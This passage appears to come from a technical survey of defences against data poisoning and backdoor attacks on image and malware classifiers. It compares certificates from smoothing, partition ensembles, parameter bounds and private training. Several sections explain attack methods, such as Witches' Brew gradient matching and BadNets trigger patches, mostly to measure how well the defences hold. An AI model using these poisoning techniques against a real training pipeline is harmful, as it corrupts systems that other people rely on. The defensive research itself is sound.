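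These backdoor tests assume correct labels, so they don't cover the original stop-sign attack. In separate tests, the attacker could change the training images and give them false labels, but could not change the test input. Bags for the digits contained only 30 images, and each label stayed correct with probability 0.9. On the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on both images and labels gave certificates for up to 3.5% poison, or about 455 images. Bagging alone, with bags of 30, can certify at most 2.3%.

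Training thousands of models takes less compute than it sounds, because the bags are small. On the digits 1 and 7, each model makes 200 passes through 100 images, which is 20,000 image presentations. Each model trained for the RAB comparison made 20 passes through all 13,007 images, about 13 times as many presentations.

With fewer models, though, the defender is less sure of the vote shares. Rose and Oprea allow a total probability of 0.001 that any bound across the whole test set is wrong, so the probability allowed for each image and class is very small. If all the models agree, the lower bound on the top class's share is about 0.98 with 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 and about 0.998 with 10,000 models on MNIST.

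### When noise helps

Plain bagging had the highest certified accuracy when the certificate did not have to cover any poison, because noise makes the models less accurate. Whether noise is worth this loss depends mainly on how much the attacker can change each training image.

In tests on MNIST without a trigger or false labels, Rose and Oprea used bags of 100 and $\sigma=0.5$. Noise greatly increased the amount of poison they could certify when each change had length at most 1, but at a length of 2 the certificate was hardly better than with bagging alone. This is because, if a bag contains one poisoned image, $D_s$ is 0.68 for a change of length 1 and 0.95 for a change of length 2, compared with 1 for bagging alone. More noise would lower these values but would also make the digits harder to learn.

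If the attacker can replace whole images or paste in a large patch, the defender should use plain bagging for the training data. Certifying against a trigger on the test input still requires randomising that input, heavily if the trigger is large.

Noise is harder to use on labels. Rose and Oprea found that label noise improved on bagging only for the two-class tasks. A model can recognise a digit even when all of the image's hundreds of pixels are noisy, but each image has only one label, and changing it removes the information the model is supposed to learn from.

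Gaussian noise was generally the best choice, but the best kind of noise depends on how the threat model measures distance. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit was on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and only below about 1.2% poison. Under that limit, Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, slightly outperformed Gaussian noise at 1.5% poison and above. Rose and Oprea say they do not understand the trade-off between subsampling and noise very well, so a defender must currently find good settings by experiment.

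### A different noise level for each image

All these methods use the same noise level for every image. Qiao and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because some images lie closer to the decision boundary than others. Noise that is harmless for a clear photograph can push a borderline one into the wrong class. Their method, Cert-SSBD, gives borderline images less noise and clear ones more.

The defender chooses these noise levels by gradient ascent. The certified radius has no formula that can be optimised directly, so the defender maximises a related quantity estimated from random samples. The defender then trains several models on the data with the chosen noise and combines their votes. Qiao and colleagues report better certification than existing methods on benchmark datasets.

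However, RAB's proof no longer applies, because it assumes that an attack shifts the noisy data without changing the noise. If the noise level depends on the image, an attacker who alters an image may also alter its noise level.

Even a small difference in noise level can matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.50$ has a length of about 27.7, which rarely varies by more than 1. With $\sigma=0.51$, the length is about 28.3. The two noise levels are about as easy to tell apart as two images at a distance of 0.78 under the original noise. This distance is larger than the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example.

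Qiao and colleagues recognise that existing certificates don't apply when the noise varies. They store the certified region around each input and adjust new regions so that they don't overlap with earlier ones. This keeps the predictions within each region consistent, since an input could otherwise fall into two regions with different predictions. A guarantee against poisoning must also account for the noise levels of the training images, because the defender chooses these levels after the attacker has changed the data. Either the proof has to bound how much the attacker can affect the levels, or the defender has to choose them without using the untrusted data.

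Like RAB's, the underlying guarantee applies to a fixed test input that may already contain the trigger. Better noise levels may increase the number of certified inputs, but they don't provide the joint guarantee.

### Removing the noise before training

Another possible defence against clean-label poisoning is to keep the noise level fixed and denoise the images before training. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the training images, uses a diffusion model to estimate the original images, and trains on these estimates. Diffusion models can do this because they generate images by removing noise in small steps.

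RAB's certificate still holds with denoising, because the proof makes no assumptions about the learner and we can treat the diffusion model as the first step of training. No processing of the noisy data can make the clean and poisoned versions easier to distinguish. If denoising makes the models more accurate and their votes more consistent, $p_A$ rises and the certified radius grows at the same noise level.

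The certificate then covers the same attacks as RAB's, which are changes to training images with a limited total length. It does not cover false labels, and it covers a trigger on the test input only if the defender adds noise to that input as well. The required noise still grows with the square root of the number of poisoned images.

The defender must obtain the diffusion model without using the untrusted dataset. Otherwise, the attacker could influence training through the diffusion model, and the noise added later would not hide that influence. The defender must also still train many models, each on a newly noised copy of the data. Denoising the dataset once and training a single model may well stop an attack, but it gives no certificate because one model is not enough to estimate the vote shares.

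## Voting over separate parts of the data, and bounds on the training run

A partition ensemble divides the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part and predicts by a vote among the models. Adding or removing an example affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote, so the defender can compute the certificate by counting votes. This requires no sampling, whereas smoothing the training set estimates vote shares from a random sample of models, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

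### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the basic method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA). The part each example goes into must depend only on that example. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts $k$ and use the remainder to choose the part. If the defender instead assigned images to the parts in turn, an attacker could insert one at the front and move all the others to different parts. Training on the same part must also produce the same model every time, so the defender sorts the images and fixes the random seed.

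Let $n_c$ be the number of models that vote for the winning class $c$. Adding or removing one example changes at most one vote. At worst, this vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore stays the same under any number of additions and removals up to

$$R=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

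Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, with 140 votes for "stop", 90 for "speed limit" and 20 for "yield". After 25 changes, the first two classes could be tied at 115 votes each. The certificate therefore covers 25 changes if "stop" wins ties, but only 24 if "speed limit" does.

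Here too, altering a photograph counts as two changes, because its new pixel values may put it in a different part. A certificate for 25 changes therefore covers 25 uploaded photographs but only 12 altered ones. The theorem also counts a flipped label as two changes, although it affects only one vote, because the image stays in the same part under the pixel-sum rule.

The certificate already allows for an attacker who knows the rule and can send each poisoned image to a different part. It also holds for any number of test inputs, whereas with sampled certificates the chance of at least one error grows as the defender certifies more inputs.

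### Why more parts cost accuracy

Even a unanimous vote can be certified against at most $k/2$ changes. More parts raise this limit but leave each model with less data. The first three columns of results below are Levine and Feizi's for CIFAR-10. The certified accuracies come from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), which repeats the experiment with 50 and 250 parts.

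| Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy, 10 changes | Certified accuracy, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – | – |

The best number of parts depends on how much poison the defender expects. Fifty parts are slightly better against 10 changes, but 250 are much better against 20. Against 50 changes (0.1% of the training set), an ensemble of 50 models cannot certify any test images, while 250 models certify 13.6% of them. All these ensembles are far less accurate than the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the purification experiments, most of which classified over 90% of clean images correctly.

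Classifying handwritten digits takes less data. With 3,000 parts of only 20 images each, the models averaged 49.5% accuracy, but their vote was 93.4% accurate. For half the test images, the vote's prediction was certified not to change under at least 509 changes to the training set, or about 0.85% of its size.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that something like this trade-off is unavoidable. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ examples to make accurate predictions, no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones. DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit if it uses that learner, because splitting the data into parts of size $n$ gives $N/n$ voting models. If the conjecture is right, the main way to improve these certificates substantially is to find models that learn from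 less data.

If the attacker can only flip labels, the images are trustworthy, so Levine and Feizi let every model use features learned from all the images without labels. Each model then needs only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.5% to 89.0%, and half the test images had certificates for at least 392 flipped labels. The earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which smooths the labels, had reached 175. But an attacker who can also change images could corrupt the shared features and affect every vote.

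These certified accuracies all assume that the attacker can choose different poison for each test image. In reality, the attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them. For a single change and 50 parts, Wang and colleagues calculated that accuracy over the whole test set could not fall below 68.8%, compared with a certified accuracy of 67.9%. The difference was under one percentage point in all their tests, but they compared the two only for a single change.

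### Finite Aggregation: reusing each example

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned example switches a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Some of the affected models may already vote for the runner-up, and poisoning them gains the attacker nothing. DPA cannot strengthen its certificate much by accounting for this, because the attacker can target parts whose models vote for the winner.

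Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues' method, makes such targeting harder. The defender divides the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, each on $d$ of those parts. Each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data, and each example is used to train $d$ models. Poisoning one example therefore affects the same share of the models as before, but the attacker can no longer target one vulnerable model at a time.

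With $k=50$ and $d=16$, there are 800 models, and each example reaches 16 of them. Suppose 10 of these vote "stop", 4 vote "speed limit" and 2 vote "yield". Switching all of them to "speed limit" narrows the gap by two votes for each "stop" model and one for each "yield" model, which makes 22 votes. If all 16 had voted "stop", it would narrow by 32. In general, changing an example in small part $j$ reduces the gap between the vote shares of $c$ and $c'$ by at most

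$$\frac1k\big(1+v_{c\mid j}-v_{c'\mid j}\big)$$

where $v_{c\mid j}$ is the share of votes for $c$ among the $d$ models that use part $j$. For $R$ changes, the certificate adds up the $R$ largest of these reductions. When the models all agree, each reduction is $2/k$, just as in DPA, so the method helps only with disputed images.

On CIFAR-10 with $k=50$ and $d=32$, certified accuracy against 10 changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. To get this gain, the defender had to train 1,600 models instead of 50.

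### Run-Off Election: using second preferences

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) gets more information from the models without training any extra ones. A first vote selects the top two classes. In a second vote, each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, even if its first choice was another class.

Suppose 250 models give "stop" 100 votes, "speed limit" 80 and "yield" 70, with ties going to "stop". A simple vote is certified against 10 changes. In a run-off between "stop" and "speed limit", if 50 of the 70 "yield" models rank "stop" higher, it wins by 150 to 100, and the attacker needs 26 changes to reverse this result.

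However, the attacker could eliminate "stop" in the first round by lifting both other classes above it, which takes 18 changes. A third attack would put "yield" in the run-off instead of "speed limit". If 45 of the 80 "speed limit" models prefer "stop" to "yield", "yield" starts this run-off behind by 145 to 105 and needs 21 changes to win. The smallest attack takes 18 changes, so the certificate covers up to 17 changes.

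Run-Off Election improved Finite Aggregation's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.7 points. In some cases, DPA with Run-Off Election outperformed Finite Aggregation using about 1/32 of the training compute. Clean accuracy can fall slightly, because a model's second-ranked class is less reliable than its first. Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of 12 to 27 points over earlier methods with a "boosted" version of DPA, but most of that improvement comes from extra training of the individual models. On CIFAR-10, the run-off itself added at most 3.7 points to boosted DPA.

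### PECAN: adding protection against the trigger

Like bagging, DPA gives the same-input promise, whatever the trigger's size. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this promise protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would fail on a model trained without poisoned data.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) certifies against poisoned training data and test-time triggers together. It divides the data as DPA does, then applies an existing certificate for small changes to the test input to each model. One such method, CROWN-IBP, starts from the range of values each input feature could take and calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer. If the predicted class scores highest throughout the final range, no allowed trigger can change that model's answer.

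Let $N_1$ be the number of models that vote for the winner with such a certificate, $N_2$ the number that vote for the runner-up with one, and $N_3$ the number with no certificate. PECAN assumes that the attacker can turn all $N_3$ models to the runner-up with the trigger alone. The number of training changes it can cover is then

$$R=\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-\mathbb 1[c'<c]}{2}\right\rfloor$$

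where $c'$ is now the runner-up.

In the first stop-sign example, 140 models voted "stop", 90 "speed limit" and 20 "yield". Suppose 10 of the "stop" models and 5 of the "speed limit" models have no test-time certificate. With ties going to "stop", the ensemble is certified against $(130-85-15)/2=15$ changes, compared with 25 without a trigger. Each uncertified "stop" model lowers this number by one, while the uncertified "speed limit" models don't affect it because they already vote for the runner-up.

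Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with their earlier method, BagFlip, against attackers who could change one feature of the test input. PECAN certified many more inputs on CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a malware dataset, because the noise that BagFlip needs works poorly on both datasets. With a convolutional network on the handwritten digits, BagFlip still certified some images when 0.98% to 1.63% of the training set was poisoned, while PECAN certified none.

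### What PECAN's low attack success rates include

In tests against actual attacks, PECAN returned a prediction only when its certificate covered the amount of poison used. BadNets attacks that poisoned 0.2% of the training images without changing their labels succeeded 90.2% of the time on average without a defence and 0.7% of the time with PECAN.

In telling airplanes from birds, however, PECAN classified only 22.9% of triggered images correctly and abstained on most of the rest. On the digits, it classified 80.9% correctly, but the setting that Zhang and colleagues chose for its patch certificate made it identical to DPA. They chose this setting to maximise the difference between accuracy and attack success, a difference that a defender couldn't measure without triggered images.

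The malware test used an attack that changes just three of 2,351 features and poisons 0.1% of the training set. PECAN and DPA both divided the data into 3,000 parts:

| Defence | Triggered malware classified as harmless | Triggered malware detected | No answer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Isolation Forest | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% |
| DPA | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
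| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% |
| Feature Partition Aggregation | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% |

Isolation Forest deletes training examples that look unusual and gives no guarantee. PECAN let less malware through, mainly because it usually made no prediction. If it always made one, it would do only slightly better than Isolation Forest on triggered malware, and worse on clean inputs.

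The abstentions result from the size of the poisoning budget. Poisoning 0.1% of EMBER's 600,000 examples means altering 600, which counts as 1,200 additions and removals. To certify a prediction against that many changes, at least 2,700 of the 3,000 models must vote for the same class and have test-time certificates. A company could send files that get abstentions to human analysts, but an attacker might then overwhelm the analysts by causing more abstentions.

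Feature Partition Aggregation gives each model a separate subset of the features instead of a subset of the examples. A fixed trigger of three features can then affect at most three models. The method did better than PECAN in this case, but its certificate does not cover false labels or added examples. It abstained on all of the images, whose patches covered many pixels.

Test-time certification also limits model size. CROWN-IBP currently works only with simple networks. A more powerful method took 42 minutes to certify one Tiny ImageNet image for 100 ResNets.

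### Bounding the loss after ordinary training

A partition ensemble replaces one model with many weaker ones. Another approach keeps the usual training algorithm and calculates how far poisoning could change its result.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang did this for a model's average loss in their 2017 paper *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker adds up to $\alpha n$ examples to $n$ clean ones. The defender first discards outliers, so the remaining poison must lie in some set $F$ of plausible examples, and then finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss. If the filter keeps the clean data $D_c$ and losses are never negative, then

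$$\frac1n\sum_{z\in D_c}\ell(\hat\theta;z)\ \le\ \min_\theta\Big[\frac1n\sum_{z\in D_c}\ell(\theta;z)+\alpha\max_{z\in F}\ell(\theta;z)\Big]$$

The left side is the trained model's loss on the clean data. It cannot exceed that model's loss on the clean and poisoned data together, which is by definition the minimum over all parameters. Replacing every poisoned example with the worst one in $F$ can only raise this minimum, which gives the right side.

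For example, suppose some linear classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in $F$. If the attacker adds 3% poison, the trained model's clean loss is at most $0.05+0.03\times2=0.11$. With the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every error, the model misclassifies at most 11% of the clean training examples.

The bound is useful only if the filter excludes examples with very high losses. In Steinhardt and colleagues' tests, two image tasks resisted poisoning well, but adding 3% poisoned data to a dataset of film reviews raised a classifier's test error from 12% to 23%.

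The argument assumes that the learner finds the minimum, which is realistic for linear classifiers with a convex loss but not for deep networks. As Levine and Feizi note, the guarantee also concerns overall accuracy and requires test data that resemble the clean training data. A defender cannot use it to check whether a particular stop sign is safe. Like Tao and colleagues' bound on the clean loss, the guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor.

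### Bounding every model that training could reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), by Sosnin and colleagues, instead bounds the trained parameters. The defender calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value it could take under the allowed poisoning. At each training step, the defender bounds the network's outputs and gradients for all models within the current ranges, allowing for poisoned examples, and then widens the ranges to include every possible update.

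If every model in the final ranges gives a test input the same label, poisoning cannot change that prediction. Covering a trigger as well requires the label to stay the same over a range of inputs. *FullCert* (2024) also aims to give a deterministic certificate that covers both training and inference.

The difficulty is that the calculated ranges can grow much faster than the real ones. Consider a model with one parameter $\theta$, which training pulls towards the average label $\bar y$ with a learning rate of 0.1:

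$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-0.1\,(\theta-\bar y)=0.9\,\theta+0.1\,\bar y$$

Suppose poisoning can shift $\bar y$ by up to 0.01 in either direction at each step. In the form on the right, each step shrinks the width of the range of possible $\theta$ values by 10% and then adds 0.002. If $\theta$ starts from a known value, its true range therefore never becomes wider than 0.02.

Simple interval arithmetic applied to the form on the left gives a different result, because it treats the two appearances of $\theta$ as separate unknowns. It combines the highest possible $\theta$ with the gradient for the lowest, although no single model has both. The calculated range then grows by 10% at each step instead of shrinking:

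| Training steps | True width of the range | Width by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 276 |

Here the defender can avoid the problem by rewriting the formula. In a neural network, many parameters interact through several layers, and the defender has no such simple rewrite. Better approximations track some of these relationships but take more computation. The true range may also grow, because a small early change can send training towards a different solution. These bounds are therefore most useful for small networks, short training runs and small poisoning budgets. Fine-tuning only the last layers of a trusted network also helps, because fewer parameters can change.

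### Kernels: skipping the training steps

For very wide networks, the defender can avoid following the training run. Such a network's parameters move so little during training that it behaves almost like a simpler model, whose predictions depend on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs called the neural tangent kernel. The defender can treat the trained model as the solution to an optimisation problem and analyse that problem directly, so errors do not accumulate over the training steps.

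Kernel regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, is the easiest case. The score for a test input is

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i$$

where the weights $a_i(x)$ depend on the inputs but not on the labels $y_i$. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, which changes the score by twice that amount. Suppose the score is 0.60 and the four largest positive contributions are 0.12, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Flipping the first three labels lowers the score to 0.02, so the prediction stays positive, but flipping the fourth lowers it to −0.08. The certificate covers exactly three flips, and the defender also knows that an attack with four exists.

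*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam et al., 2025) uses a support vector machine with this kind of kernel. The support vector machine's weights also depend on the labels, so the defender can't just sort the contributions. Instead, the paper expresses the search for the worst set of flips as a mixed-integer linear program. A solver can find the exact answer, but this can become very slow as the number of labelled examples grows. The kernel also contains a value for every pair of training examples, or 2.5 billion values for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

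The answer is exact for the kernel model. A real network of finite width only approximates that model, so a defender who deploys the network must also bound the difference between the two.

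## Both kinds of defence against the same attacks

A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's worst-case accuracy under attack, and an attack experiment gives an upper bound. Suppose a proof shows that no attacker who replaces 100 training images can push a classifier's accuracy below 45%, and the most damaging attack tried so far with 100 images pushes it to 80%. The worst-case accuracy is then between 45% and 80%. A better proof might raise the 45% and a better attack might lower the 80%, but no attack within the budget can push accuracy below the certified bound unless there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

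Both numbers must refer to the same data, training method and threat model. A certificate that covers up to 100 replaced images gives no bound on the damage if the attacker replaces 500.

### How loose the privacy guarantee is

Poisoning attacks can measure the gap between the two bounds for private training. Suppose changing $k$ training examples raises the share of training runs with some outcome from $p$ to $p'$. With $\delta=0$, the group bound allows an increase of at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so

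$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac1k\,\ln\frac{p'}{p}$$

If one poisoned image raises the share of runs that misclassify a particular stop sign from 10% to 30%, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln3\approx1.1$. If the privacy accountant gives a proven upper bound of 8, the true value is between 1.1 and 8.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) applied this idea to DP-SGD. Existing poisoning attacks did badly even against clipping without noise, so the paper introduced an attack that could withstand clipping. This attack gave lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ about ten times higher than previous methods, and within about a factor of ten of the proven upper bound. The number of changes a defender can certify is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so if a tighter proof brought the upper bound down to the lower bound, the defender could certify against about ten times as many poisoned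 examples.

Better accounting alone probably can't do this. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) varied the attacker's abilities to find out which of the proof's assumptions matter, and argues that DP-SGD protects better than its proof guarantees when the attacker is more constrained. But the strongest attacker can cause all the privacy loss the proof allows, according to the survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023). The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes the attacker can see the model after every training step. Someone who uploads photographs for a scraper to find sees none of these models, but a proof would have to use that fact to give a stronger certificate against them.

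### Gradient shaping

DP-SGD can stop some attacks even at settings that give no certificate. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that poisoned examples tend to have gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions. DP-SGD clips gradients, which limits their length, and adds noise, which obscures their direction. Hong and colleagues call this gradient shaping, and they chose the DP-SGD settings for robustness, whether or not those settings gave meaningful privacy.

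One of their attacks was a clean-label feature collision. The attacker added one poisoned image to the data the victim used to retrain an existing model, so that the model would misclassify one chosen test image. On CIFAR-10 this worked for 50% of the targets. DP-SGD with noise $\sigma=0.4$ reduced that to 21%, but the model lost 15% of its accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, clipping alone reduced attack success to 1.3%, and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. Clipping without noise gives no differential privacy, so the certified budget in that test was zero.

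Clipping alone failed once the attacker could add several poisoned examples. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, the attack succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping limit. The attacker needed an average of 1.1 poisoned examples at the loosest limit and 5.4 at the tightest, which is still very few. Adding noise of $\sigma=0.4$ cut the success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues cite this study as evidence that DP-SGD can serve as a defence, but it supports that claim mainly for attackers who control one or two examples.

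The results also depend on how the attacker chooses the poison. With 40% poison, randomly flipped labels lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by 2.8%, and clipping reduced the drop to 1.1%. An attack by Steinhardt and colleagues lowered accuracy by 17.8%, and tight clipping increased the drop to 21.7%. That attack placed all 4,320 poisoned examples at three points, and the classifier fitted those points before it adjusted to the clean data. Hong and colleagues call such poison unrealistic because anyone who looked at the data would notice thousands of identical images.

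They also examined the gradients of a backdoor attack but did not test the defence against it. They put a white square on 1% of the FashionMNIST images and labelled them "coat". The poisoned gradients stood out in the early epochs, but the difference faded as the model learned the trigger, so clipping has less of a difference to reduce later in training.

### Witches' Brew

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, built an attack directly on gradients. The attacker wants the victim's model to give one particular photograph a wrong label. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that would teach the model this wrong label, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of poisoned image $i$, which keeps its correct label. The attacker changes the poisoned images slightly to minimise

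$$1-\frac{\big\langle g_t,\ \sum_i g_i\big\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\big\|\sum_i g_i\big\|}$$

This makes the combined gradient of the poisoned images point in nearly the same direction as $g_t$, so each time the victim trains on them, the model also learns the wrong label for the photograph. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 images (1% of the training set), changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against newly trained ResNet-18 networks.

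Filtering hardly helped. In a test with 4% of the training set poisoned, one class had 2,000 poisoned images out of 5,000. Deleting the 500 most unusual images in that class removed 248 poisoned ones, while deleting 500 at random would have removed about 200.

Private training did stop the attack, but bringing the success rate below 15% reduced clean accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Even then, a certificate would not have guaranteed the protection, because altering 500 images counts as 1,000 additions and removals, and DP-SGD certificates for CIFAR-10 cover a few dozen at best under the settings described earlier.

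Adversarial training can also defend against such attacks directly. The defender creates poisoned images during training, rather than images that imitate a test-time attack, and mixes them into the batches to make the network less sensitive to poison. Its developers report that the method withstood adaptive attacks, worked under several threat models and lost less accuracy than earlier defences for the protection it gave. Like other adversarial training, it prepares the model for the kinds of attack the defender can generate, in this case poison, and provides no certificate.

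### Mixing training images

Defenders can also dilute the poison by altering the training images, which takes less computation. In *mixup*, the defender trains on averages of several images, with their labels averaged in the same way. *CutMix* pastes a patch from one image onto another, and *cutout* blacks out a patch. *MaxUp* makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, so it is a mild form of adversarial training.

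Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, tested these methods on the Witches' Brew attack, again with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. DP-SGD with a little noise left the attack's success rate at 86%, while mixing four images reduced it to 5%. This is not quite a fair test of DP-SGD, because they clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole instead of each image's gradient, so one image could still dominate a batch. They did this because the network used batch normalisation.

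They then let the attacker adapt to each defence:

| Defence | Attack success, attacker unaware of the defence | Attack success, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 73% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so chance could easily explain a difference like the one for CutMix, but not the rise from 5% to 55% for four-image mixup.

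The methods ranked differently against a backdoor. Borgnia and colleagues put a small patch on 10% of the images in the target class, which is 1% of the training set. The attack succeeded 45.6% of the time against an undefended model, 23.9% with mixup and 7.0% with CutMix. CutMix also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.3% to 95.1%. When the attacker patched every image in the class, mixup had no effect, but CutMix still reduced attack success from 98.3% to 14.1%. CutMix often produces pieces of target-class images without the patch, so the model has to learn what the class itself looks like.

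DP-InstaHide adds Laplace noise to mixup so that the method satisfies differential privacy. If the defender draws $T$ mixtures of $k$ images from a dataset of $n$, with noise of scale $\sigma$, then

$$\varepsilon\ =\ T\max\Big\{\ln\Big(1-\frac kn+\frac kn\,e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big),\ \ln\frac{n}{n-k+k\,e^{-1/(k\sigma)}}\Big\}\ \le\ \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

Borgnia and colleagues conclude that mixing $k$ images makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger, but it is still extremely weak at noise levels that leave the images usable. With 50,000 images and 50,000 mixtures of four, noise of $\sigma=16/255$ of the pixel range gives $\varepsilon\approx211$. A single poisoned image could then multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^{211}$, so the guarantee is useless. Adding the same noise once to each image, without mixing, would give $\varepsilon=1/\sigma\approx16$, which is also too large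 to be useful. Even these values are optimistic, because the theorem assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1, and for CIFAR-10 they can add up to 3,072.

In tests, MaxUp with noise of 16/255 stopped the adaptive attack completely. The theorem covers only mixup, so the evidence for this defence is experimental.

### Private training against a stamped trigger

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, compared several kinds of private training against the BadNets attack. They put a 4 × 4 patch on half the images of one class and relabelled them as another class, which poisoned about 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, they trained only the final layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Without a defence, the network had 91.2% clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time.

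More noise in DP-SGD lowered both attack success and clean accuracy. The accuracy lost for a given fall in attack success depended on the optimiser and was smallest with plain gradient descent. This sensitivity to settings may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether DP-SGD stops backdoors.

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, a partition ensemble with an extra stage. The defender trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, so each poisoned image can influence only one teacher. The researchers attribute PATE's success against the backdoor to this structure. In the extra stage, a noisy vote of the teachers labels a set of public images, and a "student" model learns from those labels. The vote threshold also mattered a great deal, because the student learns only from images on which enough teachers agree. The defender needs public images, but they can be unlabelled.

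Two other methods made only the labels private. One randomly replaces some labels, choosing replacements from the classes to which an earlier model gave high probability. The other, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then partly removes it by Bayesian inference. Both methods trained faster than DP-SGD and PATE. With little poison, ALIBI removed the effect of the attack and kept the highest accuracy of all the methods. The privacy guarantee applies to datasets that differ only in their labels, so it limits the effect of false labels but does not cover clean-label backdoors.

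### When private training makes things worse

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy itself is not a defence. They trained classifiers to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart, and the attacker replaced five training examples with copies of a test image carrying the wrong label. They measured vulnerability by the loss on that test image:

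$$V=\frac{\text{loss(private, poisoned)}-\text{loss(ordinary, clean)}}{\text{loss(ordinary, poisoned)}-\text{loss(ordinary, clean)}}$$

A perfect defence has $V=0$, and a defence that changes nothing has $V=1$. For private logistic regression, the median $V$ was 9.2 at $\varepsilon=2$, and strengthening the privacy to $\varepsilon=0.5$ worsened it to 27.3.

This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' theorem, which compares private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data. Suppose the loss is 0.01 after ordinary training on clean data and 0.03 after ordinary training on poisoned data, while private training gives 0.25 in both cases. Then $V=12$, even though the poison had no effect on the private model. The ratio combines the damage from poisoning with the damage from noise, and it becomes very large when the attack barely affects an ordinary model. Still, both kinds of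 damage matter to someone deciding whether to adopt private training. Oprea and Jagielski found that the images most vulnerable to poisoning tended to be the ones that private models misclassified most often.

Clipping without noise did better. At the best clipping limit, the median $V$ was 0.24, and clipped training was less vulnerable than ordinary training in 60% of cases. At a tighter limit, the median was 5.7. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that clipping explains much of DP-SGD's success against poisoning. Hong and colleagues' results fit this explanation for a single poisoned example but not for several, where the attack failed only after they added noise.

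### Why training can resist more poison than its certificate covers

The proof for DP-SGD has to allow for an ideal attack. On average, $k\gamma$ of the attacker's $k$ examples land in each batch. In the worst case, each one pushes the model by the full clipping length $C$ in exactly the direction that would change the prediction. Over $T$ steps these pushes add up to $k\gamma TC$, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only $\sigma C\sqrt T$. The ratio of the two is

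$$\frac{k\gamma TC}{\sigma C\sqrt T}=\frac{k\gamma\sqrt T}{\sigma}=\mu_k$$

This is the quantity that determined the certificate in the Gaussian approximation.

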